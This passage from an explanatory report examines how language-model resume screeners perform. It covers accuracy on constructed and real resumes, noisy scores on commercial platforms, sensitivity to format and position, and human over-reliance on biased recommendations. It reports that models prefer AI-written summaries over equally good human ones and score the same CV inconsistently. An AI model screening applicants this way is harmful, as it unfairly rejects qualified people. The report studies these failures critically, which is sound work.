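Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with anonymized resumes that job seekers had posted on Reddit. They added any missing requirements, then removed or added one to three qualifications as before. For software engineering jobs, criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average across the nine models. GPT-5's score fell from 0.94 to 0.87.

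Refusals account for the whole drop in criterion validity on real resumes. They rose by 10 percentage points on average, slightly more than validity fell, and the models were no more likely to choose the weaker applicant. GPT-5 picked the better applicant in 87% of the real-resume pairs and declined to choose in the other 13%, so it made no wrong picks, apart from rounding. The models probably refused more often because real resumes contain jobs and skills unrelated to the ad. One missing qualification is then a smaller part of the text, and something else may seem to make up for it. On constructed resumes, average criterion validity was also 0.06 lower for nurse practitioners than for software engineers.

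Some of the failures may not be mistakes. One job description asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One resume listed a computer science degree from Harvard, and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models declined to choose, which the test counted as wrong. But an applicant with enough experience could meet that requirement without a degree, so the two may have been equal on this point. Another pair of resumes differed only by a sentence about "technical curiosity" in the opening summary, and six of nine models treated the applicants as equal. Many recruiters would probably do the same.

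Average criterion validity was about 0.67 when the added or missing qualification appeared only in the summary, compared with 0.83 when it appeared elsewhere in the resume. There were only 28 summary-only cases, and nearly all concerned soft skills. Still, this is the kind of information the Google DeepMind team asks for in its short note.

### Tests against real hiring outcomes

*RecruitBench*, a student project by Sood at Stanford, tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on both constructed and real applicants. The constructed set had 26 resumes, including seven stuffed with keywords or inflated credentials. The model rejected all seven, and its AUC on the set was between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the setup (0.5 is guessing).

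The real set contained 1,594 candidates for 18 startup jobs, and the task was to identify who had reached an interview. On the 470 candidates that Sood held back for testing, GPT-5.2 scored 0.62 with only the resume, the job description and a prompt. It scored 0.66 when the prompt also described what the hiring manager wanted, taken from a recorded conversation, and 0.685 when it was also given similar candidates whom the company had accepted. The best keyword method scored 0.545 and TF–IDF 0.483, about the same as guessing.

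The test was hard because professional recruiters had already screened out the obviously unsuitable candidates before the company saw them. The label records whom the companies chose to interview, not who would have been good at the job. Still, the test is a fair picture of the final cut, when all the remaining applicants look plausible, and the model's results were much closer to guessing than to its results on constructed resumes. For at least one of the 18 jobs, the version with only a prompt picked none of the candidates who had been interviewed. The test set had only about eight such people per job on average, so one bad result isn't surprising, but an employer relying on it for that job would have rejected them all.

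The larger outcome study is *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues at Eightfold, which sells its own matching model. The researchers took about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024 and counted a candidate as successful if the candidate reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a job. Nine general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77. Eightfold's model, which the company trained on hiring data, had an AUC of 0.85.

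In the earlier example, 60 of 500 applicants are qualified and recruiters read 100 applications. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, a tool with an AUC of 0.77 would wrongly reject about half of the qualified applicants, and a tool with an AUC of 0.85 would wrongly reject about 35%.

Eightfold has an interest in the outcome of the comparison. Its customers' recruiters may also have seen its score when they decided whom to interview, in which case the score would have influenced some of the decisions it was meant to predict. The comparison among the general models is more informative, because Eightfold had no reason to favor one of them over another. Models from five companies, at very different prices, scored within 0.03 of each other. Perhaps a resume and a job description don't contain enough information to do much better without knowing what the particular employer wants. Sood's gains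 from the hiring manager's conversation also suggest this.

None of these studies includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Newer models would probably do better on constructed pairs, where the best models of 2025 were already close to perfect when three qualifications differed. They seem less likely to be much better at predicting whom a company will interview.

### The same facts in another form

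Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, asked whether a model's choice stays the same when an applicant's qualifications don't change but the resume looks different. They used O*NET, a US database of occupations, to write 102 invented candidate profiles for 17 jobs. Each job had two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. They then turned every profile into five resumes:

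- a plain version with bullet points
- a wordier version that repeated the same facts
- a version in paragraphs
- a version with more polished, AI-style prose
- a version with the kind of jumbled text that a faulty parser produces

An automatic check removed any resume that had lost a fact or gained a skill, and 505 of the 510 passed.

The models scored each resume separately against the job's requirements, and the applicant with the higher score won. Chen and Xiao then compared the result for two applicants' plain resumes with the result for the same applicants in each of the other versions. The flip rate is the share of these comparisons in which the outcome changed.

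The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, picked the stronger applicant in 78.1% of the pairs with a known answer, but 29.6% of its comparisons flipped when the presentation changed. Mistral 7B was right in 64.4% of the pairs, and 41.4% of its comparisons flipped. Google's small Gemma 2 model had the highest flip rate, 45.6%.

A flip shows that the tool is unstable, but it isn't necessarily an error, since it may correct a wrong first result. A fifth of Chen and Xiao's comparisons are between candidates at the same level, for whom neither order is wrong. The formula counts even a change from a narrow win to a tie as a flip. So 29.6% is not the share of applicants whom the tool treats wrongly.

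For an employer, the flips may cancel out. If the model is equally accurate on every version, each new error is offset by a corrected one, and the shortlist is as good as before but contains different people. An applicant who used a two-column template, or had no help with the wording, could lose a place they would have won with the same experience presented differently.

Old keyword methods were far more stable. TF–IDF flipped in 5.2% of comparisons and BM25, a similar method, in 4.0%. But they put the stronger applicant first less than half the time, partly because a tie counts as a failure. Chen and Xiao warn that their test overstates the stability of these methods, because the different versions keep many of the same phrases.

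In Qwen2.5-7B, one model whose flips were broken down by type, jumbled layout caused the most flips (47%), followed by AI polish (40%), paragraphs (38%) and extra words (25%). The order may differ for other models, and Qwen2.5-7B was barely better than the keyword methods at finding the stronger applicant. If the order does hold more widely, bad text extraction can harm applicants in two ways, by putting wrong facts into a record and by changing the score even when all the facts survive.

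Chen and Xiao tested only small models, with roughly two to eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Castleman and colleagues found that larger models are generally more accurate, so the leading commercial models would probably flip less often, but Chen and Xiao's study can't show how much less.

### One CV, several scores

Commercial products can give the same resume different scores. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International used free trials to try two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July, describes a test with ten identical ads for a legal officer and ten identical candidates, each of whom applied to one ad. Talenteria's scores for the same CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. For a technologist job, one CV's scores ranged from 1.9 to 3.3.

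Manatal was steadier. It gave eight of the ten technologist applications the same match of 28%, and the other two came out differently.

Privacy International then set a rejection threshold of 6 on Talenteria and applied again. Two of the legal officer applications scored below 6, so the same CV would have passed or failed depending on the run. The technologist CV scored below 6 every time. Noise of this size can determine whether applicants near the threshold pass, but it makes little difference to anyone far from it. Many applicants may be near the threshold, particularly if the employer has set it to pass only as many people as its recruiters have time to review.

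The software also didn't apply the threshold properly. It left the two low-scoring legal officer applications unsorted, along with one that had scored 7. It moved only two technologist applications to the rejected folder, both of which had scored 2.83, though others had the same score. These mistakes happened to keep some applicants from being rejected, but an employer that read only the applications marked to proceed would have missed the legal officer application that scored 7.

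Talenteria also lets employers write knockout questions, and its AI judges the answers. Privacy International asked which programming languages the candidate knew and gave "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. The test candidates listed Rust, JS (the usual abbreviation of JavaScript), C++, Python, SQL and some AI tools. The platform gave them one star out of four and marked the answer "No match" because it lacked Java and C# and included languages that weren't on the list.

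A low mark would be defensible if the job involved writing Java from the first day, but marking somebody down for knowing more languages is not. Privacy International argues that a technical recruiter would expect a programmer who knows C++ and Rust to learn the rest easily. Talenteria replied that knockout questions are meant for strict requirements, such as a license or the right to work in a country. According to Privacy International, the setup page in the trial didn't include that explanation.

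Talenteria also said that its product has changed since the test. It now runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of a model from the GPT-4 generation and has new scoring logic, so some of the results "may not reflect the current product". This objection is reasonable, and the spread of Talenteria's scores today may not be 5.5 to 7.23. But the company also said it releases a new version about once a month, so different versions may score two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart. An employer's own test of the tool may also soon be out of date. Manatal didn't reply.

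### Why the same applicant gets different scores

Part of the variation comes from the way language models produce text. A model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of its answer, and the software then picks one. Suppose that, for one CV, the model gives a 50% probability to a score of 7, 30% to a 6 and 20% to a 5. If the software draws at random from these probabilities, the applicant gets a 5 in about one run in five and is rejected if the threshold is 6.

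Developers can turn off the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable answer. Small differences can remain, because providers split the work among many processors and rounding can change which of two nearly tied answers ranks first. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated an unchanged test in which a language model compared chatbots' answers, a task similar to comparing resumes. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. A vendor that checks only the overall score would conclude that its tool is stable.

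Setting the temperature to zero makes a score repeatable but no less arbitrary. If a 7 is only slightly more probable than a 5, a different verb in the resume could make the 5 more probable, and the applicant would then get a 5 every time.

The wording of the employer's instructions can also affect how well a model picks the better applicant. When Castleman and colleagues had a person rephrase their prompt without changing its meaning, the criterion validity of Gemma 3 12B fell from 0.96 to 0.69, while GPT-5 stayed at 0.94. Chen and Xiao found that the prompt's technical format matters too. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's. Llama 3.1 8B put the stronger applicant first in 78% of pairs when the prompt included these markers and in 62% when it didn't. A recruiter who buys a finished product probably wouldn't know whether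 its prompts include them.

The form of the answer also matters. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used much the same method as Castleman and colleagues to build 210 resumes for 14 jobs in India. Fifteen experts who checked the intended order of the resumes agreed with it 81% of the time on average. Four recent open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then judged every resume 20 times. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected added and removed qualifications better than pass/fail decisions did. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the complete resume an average of 72.0 and a version without three required skills 59.5, but passed both every time it had to say yes or no.

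In that example the yes-or-no question favored the applicant, but the score can also be the more favorable of the two, because models use the scale differently. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's own passes from its own failures was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Suppose a vendor moves from the first model to the second and the employer keeps its threshold at 60. The software would still pass an applicant with a 65, although that score is a clear pass for the first model and a fail for the second. Even a perfectly adjusted threshold wouldn't make two models agree about individuals. In *AutoScreen-FW*, three OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3) reached different final judgments on 39% of the resumes.

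Comparing applicants side by side avoids the problem of scales, but the order of the resumes can affect the result. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest resume did best when it came last. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite bias, in favor of candidates near the start of the list. An employer can't correct for position with a fixed bonus, because the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task.

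### Do models prefer resumes written by AI?

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether arbitrary differences also arise from who or what wrote the text. They took 2,245 resumes that people had written before language models were common and removed the summary at the top of each. Several models then wrote new summaries from the rest of each resume. Each model then had to choose between its own summary and the human one for the same person.

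Most models strongly preferred their own summaries. After the researchers adjusted for features such as length, vocabulary and tone, the preference of the five larger models was between 67% and 82%. Each figure is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one, so GPT-4o, at 82%, would pick its own 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The preference was smaller, but still present, when the models only polished the applicant's own summary, which is closer to what many job seekers do.

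The models may prefer their own summaries because those summaries are better. To check this, the researchers asked 18 people to judge a sample of the pairs without knowing who had written each summary. The three models in this part of the study tended to choose their own text even when the human judges preferred the other one. This is good evidence of a bias, although the judges were online participants rather than recruiters, and they compared the writing rather than the applicants.

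The setup probably exaggerates the effect on hiring. The models saw only the two summaries, without the rest of the resume or a job description, so they had little besides style to judge. In a simulation closer to real screening, the researchers gave a model ten resumes, five with human-written summaries and five with its own, and asked it to shortlist four. Applicants with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list, depending on the occupation. Without bias, each applicant would have a 40% chance. The results imply a chance of about 44% to 49% for applicants with the model's summary and 31% to 36% for the others. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting.

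Xu and colleagues think that models recognize their own style. A model gives a high probability to the kind of phrasing it would have used, and it may rate text too highly for that reason. The evidence Xu and colleagues give for recognition is mostly indirect. It comes from earlier research and from the bias shrinking when the prompt tells the model to ignore who wrote the text.

Later work suggests that the preference isn't mainly for a model's own writing, and even in Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that evaluators prefer some models' applications regardless of the candidate's quality. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of an earlier study of AI-written communications, found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. If models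 share a taste, applicants gain little by guessing which model an employer uses, but those who write without AI are still at a disadvantage.

Privacy International saw something similar on both platforms. CVs from ChatGPT scored higher than the human-written ones, even though they contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" where a human-written CV named a university. But the group had generated the ChatGPT CVs from the wording of the job ad, so the higher scores may reflect matching terms rather than style.

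### Repeated runs and other defences

Running the model several times is the simplest way to limit the effect of random variation. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends sampling several answers and taking the most frequent one, which requires more calls to the model. For numerical scores, an employer can take the average.

Talenteria's ten scores for the legal officer CV were spread over 1.73 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.56 if the scores follow a bell curve. With one run and a threshold of 6, the software would have about a 19% chance of rejecting an applicant whose long-run average is 6.5. Averaging nine runs would cut the standard deviation to a third and the chance of rejection to below 1%. At the price Anzenberg and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, $10.50 per 1,000 resumes, nine runs for 254 applicants would cost about $24.

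Repetition also reduces the effect of position if the software shuffles the applicants each time. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation* reports that this substantially improves rankings. To reduce sensitivity to wording, a tool could score several rewritten versions of each resume. If a model is right in 78.1% of comparisons and its mistakes on different versions are unrelated, a majority vote over five versions would be right about 93% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because some mistakes must persist from one version to the next. If the mistakes were unrelated, the flip rate would be about 34%, but Chen and Xiao measured 29.6%, even with equally qualified pairs included.

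Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the preference for AI text. Telling the model to ignore the source reduced the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Having each model vote with two very small models that had little or no such preference worked better, reducing the bias to between 23% and 30% for all three.

The second result is less impressive than it looks. Replacing the small models with two coin tosses would halve any bias, to 41% for GPT-4o, because the coin tosses would outvote the large model a quarter of the time. They would do so just as often when the large model had correctly picked the better applicant. One of the two small models, Llama 3.2 3B, put the stronger applicant first in only 55% of pairs in Chen and Xiao's test. An employer that used this remedy could reduce bias toward AI-written text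 but wrongly reject more applicants.

Roy and colleagues recommend that an employer run a small pilot on its own jobs before choosing a model and a threshold. The employees' resumes suggested earlier for testing keyword filters would work here too, as long as the employer runs each one several times and in more than one format.

Averaging repeated scores reduces only the random part of the error. If a tool consistently underrates a qualified applicant, with a long-run average score of 5.7 when the threshold is 6, a single run would pass that person by luck about 30% of the time. The average of nine runs would pass them about 5% of the time.

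## Do recruiters catch the tool's mistakes?

Averaging repeated scores can't help an applicant whom the tool underrates every time. Someone has to open the application and disagree with the score. Employers and vendors often say that a human makes the final decision, but a recruiter can make every final decision without seeing most of the applications.

### Three ways to keep a human in charge

In some companies, a recruiter reads every application with the tool's score beside it. In others, the recruiter reads only the highest-scoring applications. Elsewhere, the software lists whom to advance and whom to reject, and a manager approves the list.

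A recruiter can catch a false rejection only by reading the application, so one who reads only the top of the ranking will miss any further down. In the earlier example, the recruiter can't recover the 150 qualified people whom the tool rejected, and may reject more of those who got through. Lerner and Bergman's recruiters rejected roughly a third of the engineers who had passed an interview. If this recruiter also rejects a third of the 350 remaining qualified applicants, the employer loses about 267 of its 500, or 53%.

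A manager who approves a list of names and scores can catch the tool's mistakes only by opening the listed applications. The list contains less information than the tool had, so a manager who reads only the list has no grounds for disagreeing with the tool.

Applicants may not see much difference between AI that screens them and AI that only makes suggestions. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 1,919 US job seekers each chose eight times between two hiring systems that differed in features such as error rate, appeal process and who had the authority to decide. They valued a human decision almost as much when AI had already screened the applicants as when it only made suggestions. But if the AI has already removed some applicants, a person can't consider everyone.

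### How long it takes to read everything

*Key findings*, part of the 2026 report on automated recruitment by the ICO, the British regulator, gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. If its recruiters spent 31 seconds on each application, the median in Lerner and Bergman's study, they would need 86 hours. At one minute each, they would need 167 hours, or about four weeks' work for one person, and at five minutes each, 833 hours, or about five months.

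Five months comes to a little over eight hours per hire, which a company could probably justify if it is about to spend a year or more training each person. The time is harder to justify for a single opening with 254 applications, where five minutes each adds up to 21 hours for one hire. Half a minute per application is the fastest option, but at that speed Lerner and Bergman's recruiters were right only 55% of the time.

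An employer could save time by reading only the applications just below the threshold. Reading the nearest 1,000 for five minutes each would take 83 hours. This would catch many mistakes if the scores are roughly right, but it wouldn't help the nurses in the insurance example, whom the classifier scored far below the threshold.

### What a score does to the reader

Suppose a former teacher who moved into logistics two years ago applies for a job as a warehouse planner. A recruiter who has just seen a score of 34 out of 100 may notice how short the logistics experience is, while one who has seen an 88 may notice how quickly the teacher learned a new field. Both readings fit the resume, so nothing in it corrects the first impression. Psychologists call this effect of the score anchoring. It is one cause of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it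 enough.

The recruiter also has little reason to overrule the tool. In the earlier example, only one in 60 of the rejected applicants was qualified, so a recruiter who agreed with every rejection would be right more than 98% of the time and would almost never hear about the mistakes. If the recruiter overrules the tool and sends a weak candidate to an interview, the hiring manager will notice.

How many of the tool's mistakes a recruiter catches depends on how receptive the recruiter is to rejected applicants. Suppose the recruiter reads all 9,000 rejected applications and, like the imperfect reader described earlier, recognizes six in ten of the qualified people. The recruiter would find 90 of the 150, cutting the tool's false rejection rate from 30% to 12%. If the low scores make the recruiter less receptive, so that they recognize only two in ten, the same hours of reading would cut the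 rate only to 24%.

One remedy is to hide the score until the recruiter has written down a judgment. The tool then provides a second opinion, and recruiters can discuss the cases where the two disagree. But the recruiter still has to read every resume, and companies usually buy the tool to save that time.

### People who followed a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how far people follow such recommendations. They analyzed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant saw a short job description and five resumes at a time, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. The jobs ranged from nurse practitioner and construction manager to housekeeper and usher. Four of the resumes were about equally good, two from White men and two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers indicated the candidates'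 race through their names and their membership of groups such as student associations. The fifth resume was for a different job.

Participants did this four times, first without AI and then, in random order, with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations from a simulated AI. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models favored White candidates. They gave some participants recommendations in those proportions and others the reverse. In the severely biased round, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

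| Recommendations (high-paid jobs) | Participants chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 75% |
| Severe bias toward White candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. It favored White candidates about 74% of the time in one version and 26% in the other. When the bias was severe, participants chose White candidates for low-paid jobs 85% of the time in one version and 14% in the other.

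The 90% is the share of cases in which people picked at least two White candidates out of three, not the share of recommendations they followed. Without the AI, this would have happened about half the time, so the tool's effect is about 40 percentage points.

The experiment also doesn't directly test whether people catch false rejections. The four good candidates were about equal, so a participant who followed the AI wasn't passing over a better applicant and could reasonably let the recommendation break the tie. People may resist more when the tool marks down a clearly stronger candidate. But some participants weren't reading carefully. In 15% of all rounds, they picked the candidate whose resume was for a different job, although the AI never recommended that person. Wilson and colleagues left those rounds out of the analysis.

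Distrusting the AI didn't reliably protect people from its influence. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favor White candidates for high-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. The researchers found no sign that hiring experience or knowledge of AI made a difference, though probably few participants were professional recruiters. Recruiters may not do much better. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who said they were skeptical of AI tended to accept its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent.

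Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates seemed to help. In the test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times are supposed to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and social status. Half the participants took it before they chose candidates, and the others took it afterwards. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices, so any benefit may come from thinking about bias just before the task.

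### When does a human decision count in law?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An employer can make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them or another law allows them. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU but loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, British employers have been allowed to use automated decisions since February 5, 2026, if they provide certain safeguards. *When the computer says no*, by the law firm Blake Morgan, lists these safeguards as telling applicants about the decision, letting them contest it and offering a human review. The old restrictions still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health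 or ethnicity.

The safeguards apply only if the decision is "solely automated", so employers have an incentive to argue that a human took part. Under the new Article 22A of the UK law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who simply applies the software's result doesn't count. The people who designed or configured the scoring don't count either, because they did so long before anyone applied.

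Most of the employers that talked to the ICO thought they met this standard. They told hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one of its case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all of them, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the reds as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

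By this standard, rejections can count as automated decisions even when a person decides who advances. The regulator's example of meaningful involvement is a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranking isn't meaningfully involved in the decisions about everyone below it, and a manager who approves a list is meaningfully involved only if they really consider each person on it.

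The ICO's evidence comes from employers that volunteered to talk, and the ICO says these conversations were not an audit. The evidence covers the employers' procedures but not what happened to applicants, so the ICO can't say how many qualified people these employers rejected. Employers that volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator are probably more careful than average, so the practice may be more common elsewhere.

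Surveys of employers are likely to miss many cases in which no one really checks the tool's decisions. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The ICO cites one by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British human resources and recruiting professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Neither figure would include the manager in the case study, who would presumably say that a human reviews every candidate.

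The legal test also leaves out some false rejections. The ICO doesn't consider the result of a yes-or-no knockout question a "decision", because the software only applies a fixed rule and doesn't evaluate the applicant. Someone who has the skill but not the degree used as a proxy for it can therefore be rejected without any of the safeguards. It is less clear how the ICO would treat a filter that calculates employment gaps from a badly parsed resume.

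A reviewer who passes the test may still miss mistakes. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had the final say, but they mostly chose the candidates the AI recommended. In the Brookings article *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, members of the same team argue that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason.

### What helped reviewers disagree

Some evidence suggests that people improve on the software when they have time or better information. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines a real recruitment platform, where recruiters produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than those of the AI alone. More deliberation was associated with fairer lists. The setting is more realistic than an online experiment with invented resumes, but a fairer list could still leave out many qualified men and women.

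Showing reviewers a tool's bias may also help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people who made parole decisions with an AI's recommendations decided more fairly when the researchers showed them the AI's bias. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. Recruiters rarely get this information about commercial tools, and the vendor may not have it either.

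General warnings seem to do less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to the same flattering chatbot with different banners, or none, above the conversation. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The study wasn't about hiring, but a note such as "scores are for guidance only" on a recruiter's dashboard is a similar label. Aylin Caliskan, who worked on the resume experiment, was reluctant to leave the problem to users. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), she said that the scientists who build these systems know the risks and need to reduce the bias themselves.

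The micro1 experiment is probably the most encouraging evidence that recruiters can catch false rejections. Recruiters who had an interview report picked people with weaker match scores and did better. The report gave them new evidence about what the candidates could do, and so a reason to disagree with the score. A recruiter with only the resume sees the same text the tool has already scored, which may be why the recruiters in Cowgill's experiment couldn't improve on the model's predictions.

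## Who bears the wrong rejections, and what can they do?

An applicant whose wrong rejection a recruiter doesn't catch can still apply elsewhere. This works well if employers make their mistakes independently. For example, if four employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent, fewer than 1% of qualified applicants are rejected by all four. But if all four use the same tool, the same 30% are rejected every time. Researchers call it systemic rejection when every employer a person applies to turns them down.

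### One set of games, 156 employers

The main evidence on systemic rejection comes from online games, not resumes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used software from pymetrics, which asked applicants to play 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the findings.

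To build a classifier for a client, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job there as positive examples and those of random people from its own database as negative examples. The classifier therefore learned how the client's staff played differently from other people, which may have little to do with who does the job well. The employer influenced the result mainly by choosing which employees to include. Each application got a score between 0 and 1, and the 41.8% that scored below 0.5 were marked "do not recommend".

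Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection. They couldn't see what the employers did next, but with an average of 2,404 applications per job, few recruiters would have had time to consider people given that label.

Most people applied only once. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four jobs, 10% got no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% (about 21 people) got none. If every job had rejected 41.8% of its applicants independently, the shares would have been about 3% and 0.02%. These estimates are rough because some jobs were much stricter than others. The researchers' baseline accounts for this by using each job's actual rejection rate, and the observed share of people with no recommendation was higher than the baseline for every number of applications.

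Sometimes the cause was that employers shared a model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies sharing a model with the same game results got the same score twice, though few people did this. More often, different models used the same game results, because pymetrics kept each applicant's results and reused them for 330 days. If someone played the games with a migraine, the results could affect every application they made through pymetrics during that time.

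But a perfect test would also reject an unsuitable applicant everywhere. The study did not measure the applicants' ability or the models' validity, so it can't show how many of the rejected people could have done the jobs. People who find a job also stop applying, so people whom the software rated poorly are probably overrepresented among those who applied ten times.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented resumes to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants who heard back from no company was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani's team suggests that repeated rejection of the same people may therefore result from employers sharing a vendor, not from screening in general. But the economists designed their resumes to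 be equally attractive, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers that don't share a vendor would tend to reject the same weak ones.

A simulation avoids the selection effect. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, as if each person had applied for every job, and got results for 939 of them. Every one of them was recommended by at least 52 models. Since no one applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers also drew smaller random sets from the models each applicant might have met, judging by where people with overlapping applications had applied. Applicants had to face 25 models before the systemic rejection rate fell below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions were independent. A recommendation only gets the application to a recruiter, so getting an interview could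 take more than 25.

It is unclear whether resume tools behave the same way. Two employers that use the same language model usually give it different criteria, and the same tool can score one CV differently on two occasions, as Privacy International found with Talenteria. That inconsistency can hurt an applicant just above the threshold, but it gives one just below it another chance at the next employer. If a vendor makes its scores perfectly repeatable but no more accurate, the applicant below the threshold loses that chance.

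### The four-fifths rule

Systemic rejection can happen to anyone, but US law addresses the narrower question of whether a hiring method turns away one group much more often than another. Under federal guidelines from 1978, an investigator divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If this impact ratio is below 0.8 (the "four-fifths rule") and the gap is too large to be chance, the method has an adverse impact on the group.

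Across all the pymetrics data, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is not low enough to be flagged. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

The guidelines, however, apply to each job separately, and adding jobs together can hide large differences. In this invented example, 100 White and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs:

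| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Job B | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 60% | 55% | 0.92 |

Each job fails the test, one against Black applicants and the other against White applicants, but the combined figures pass easily.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore checked the jobs one at a time, leaving out any with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. That left 772 jobs for the comparison of Black applicants, of which 136 showed adverse impact. Some of these results would be due to chance, since there were hundreds of tests, and correcting for this reduced the number to 82, or 10.6%. These jobs received 26% of all applications from Black people, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these jobs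 at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed, nearly 29% of those they sent to these jobs. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of jobs showed adverse impact, and these jobs received 15% of their applications. The true numbers are probably higher, since about 60% of applicants didn't state their race.

This happened although pymetrics tried to remove such disparities from each model before using it. A study funded by the company had inspected seven of its models and confirmed that it trained them under this constraint. Later applicants may have differed from the people in the company's test data.

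Adverse impact compares selection rates between groups, so it does not measure false rejections. If a tool wrongly rejects 30% of the qualified people in every group, and the groups are otherwise alike, its impact ratio is 1.0 and an investigator has no adverse impact to look into. Adverse impact is also not automatically illegal. The employer can defend the tool by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, and applicants can reply that a less discriminatory method would serve as well. In practice, US discrimination law makes an employer prove that its tool works only after somebody has shown that the tool has an adverse impact.

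### Do resume tools favor some names?

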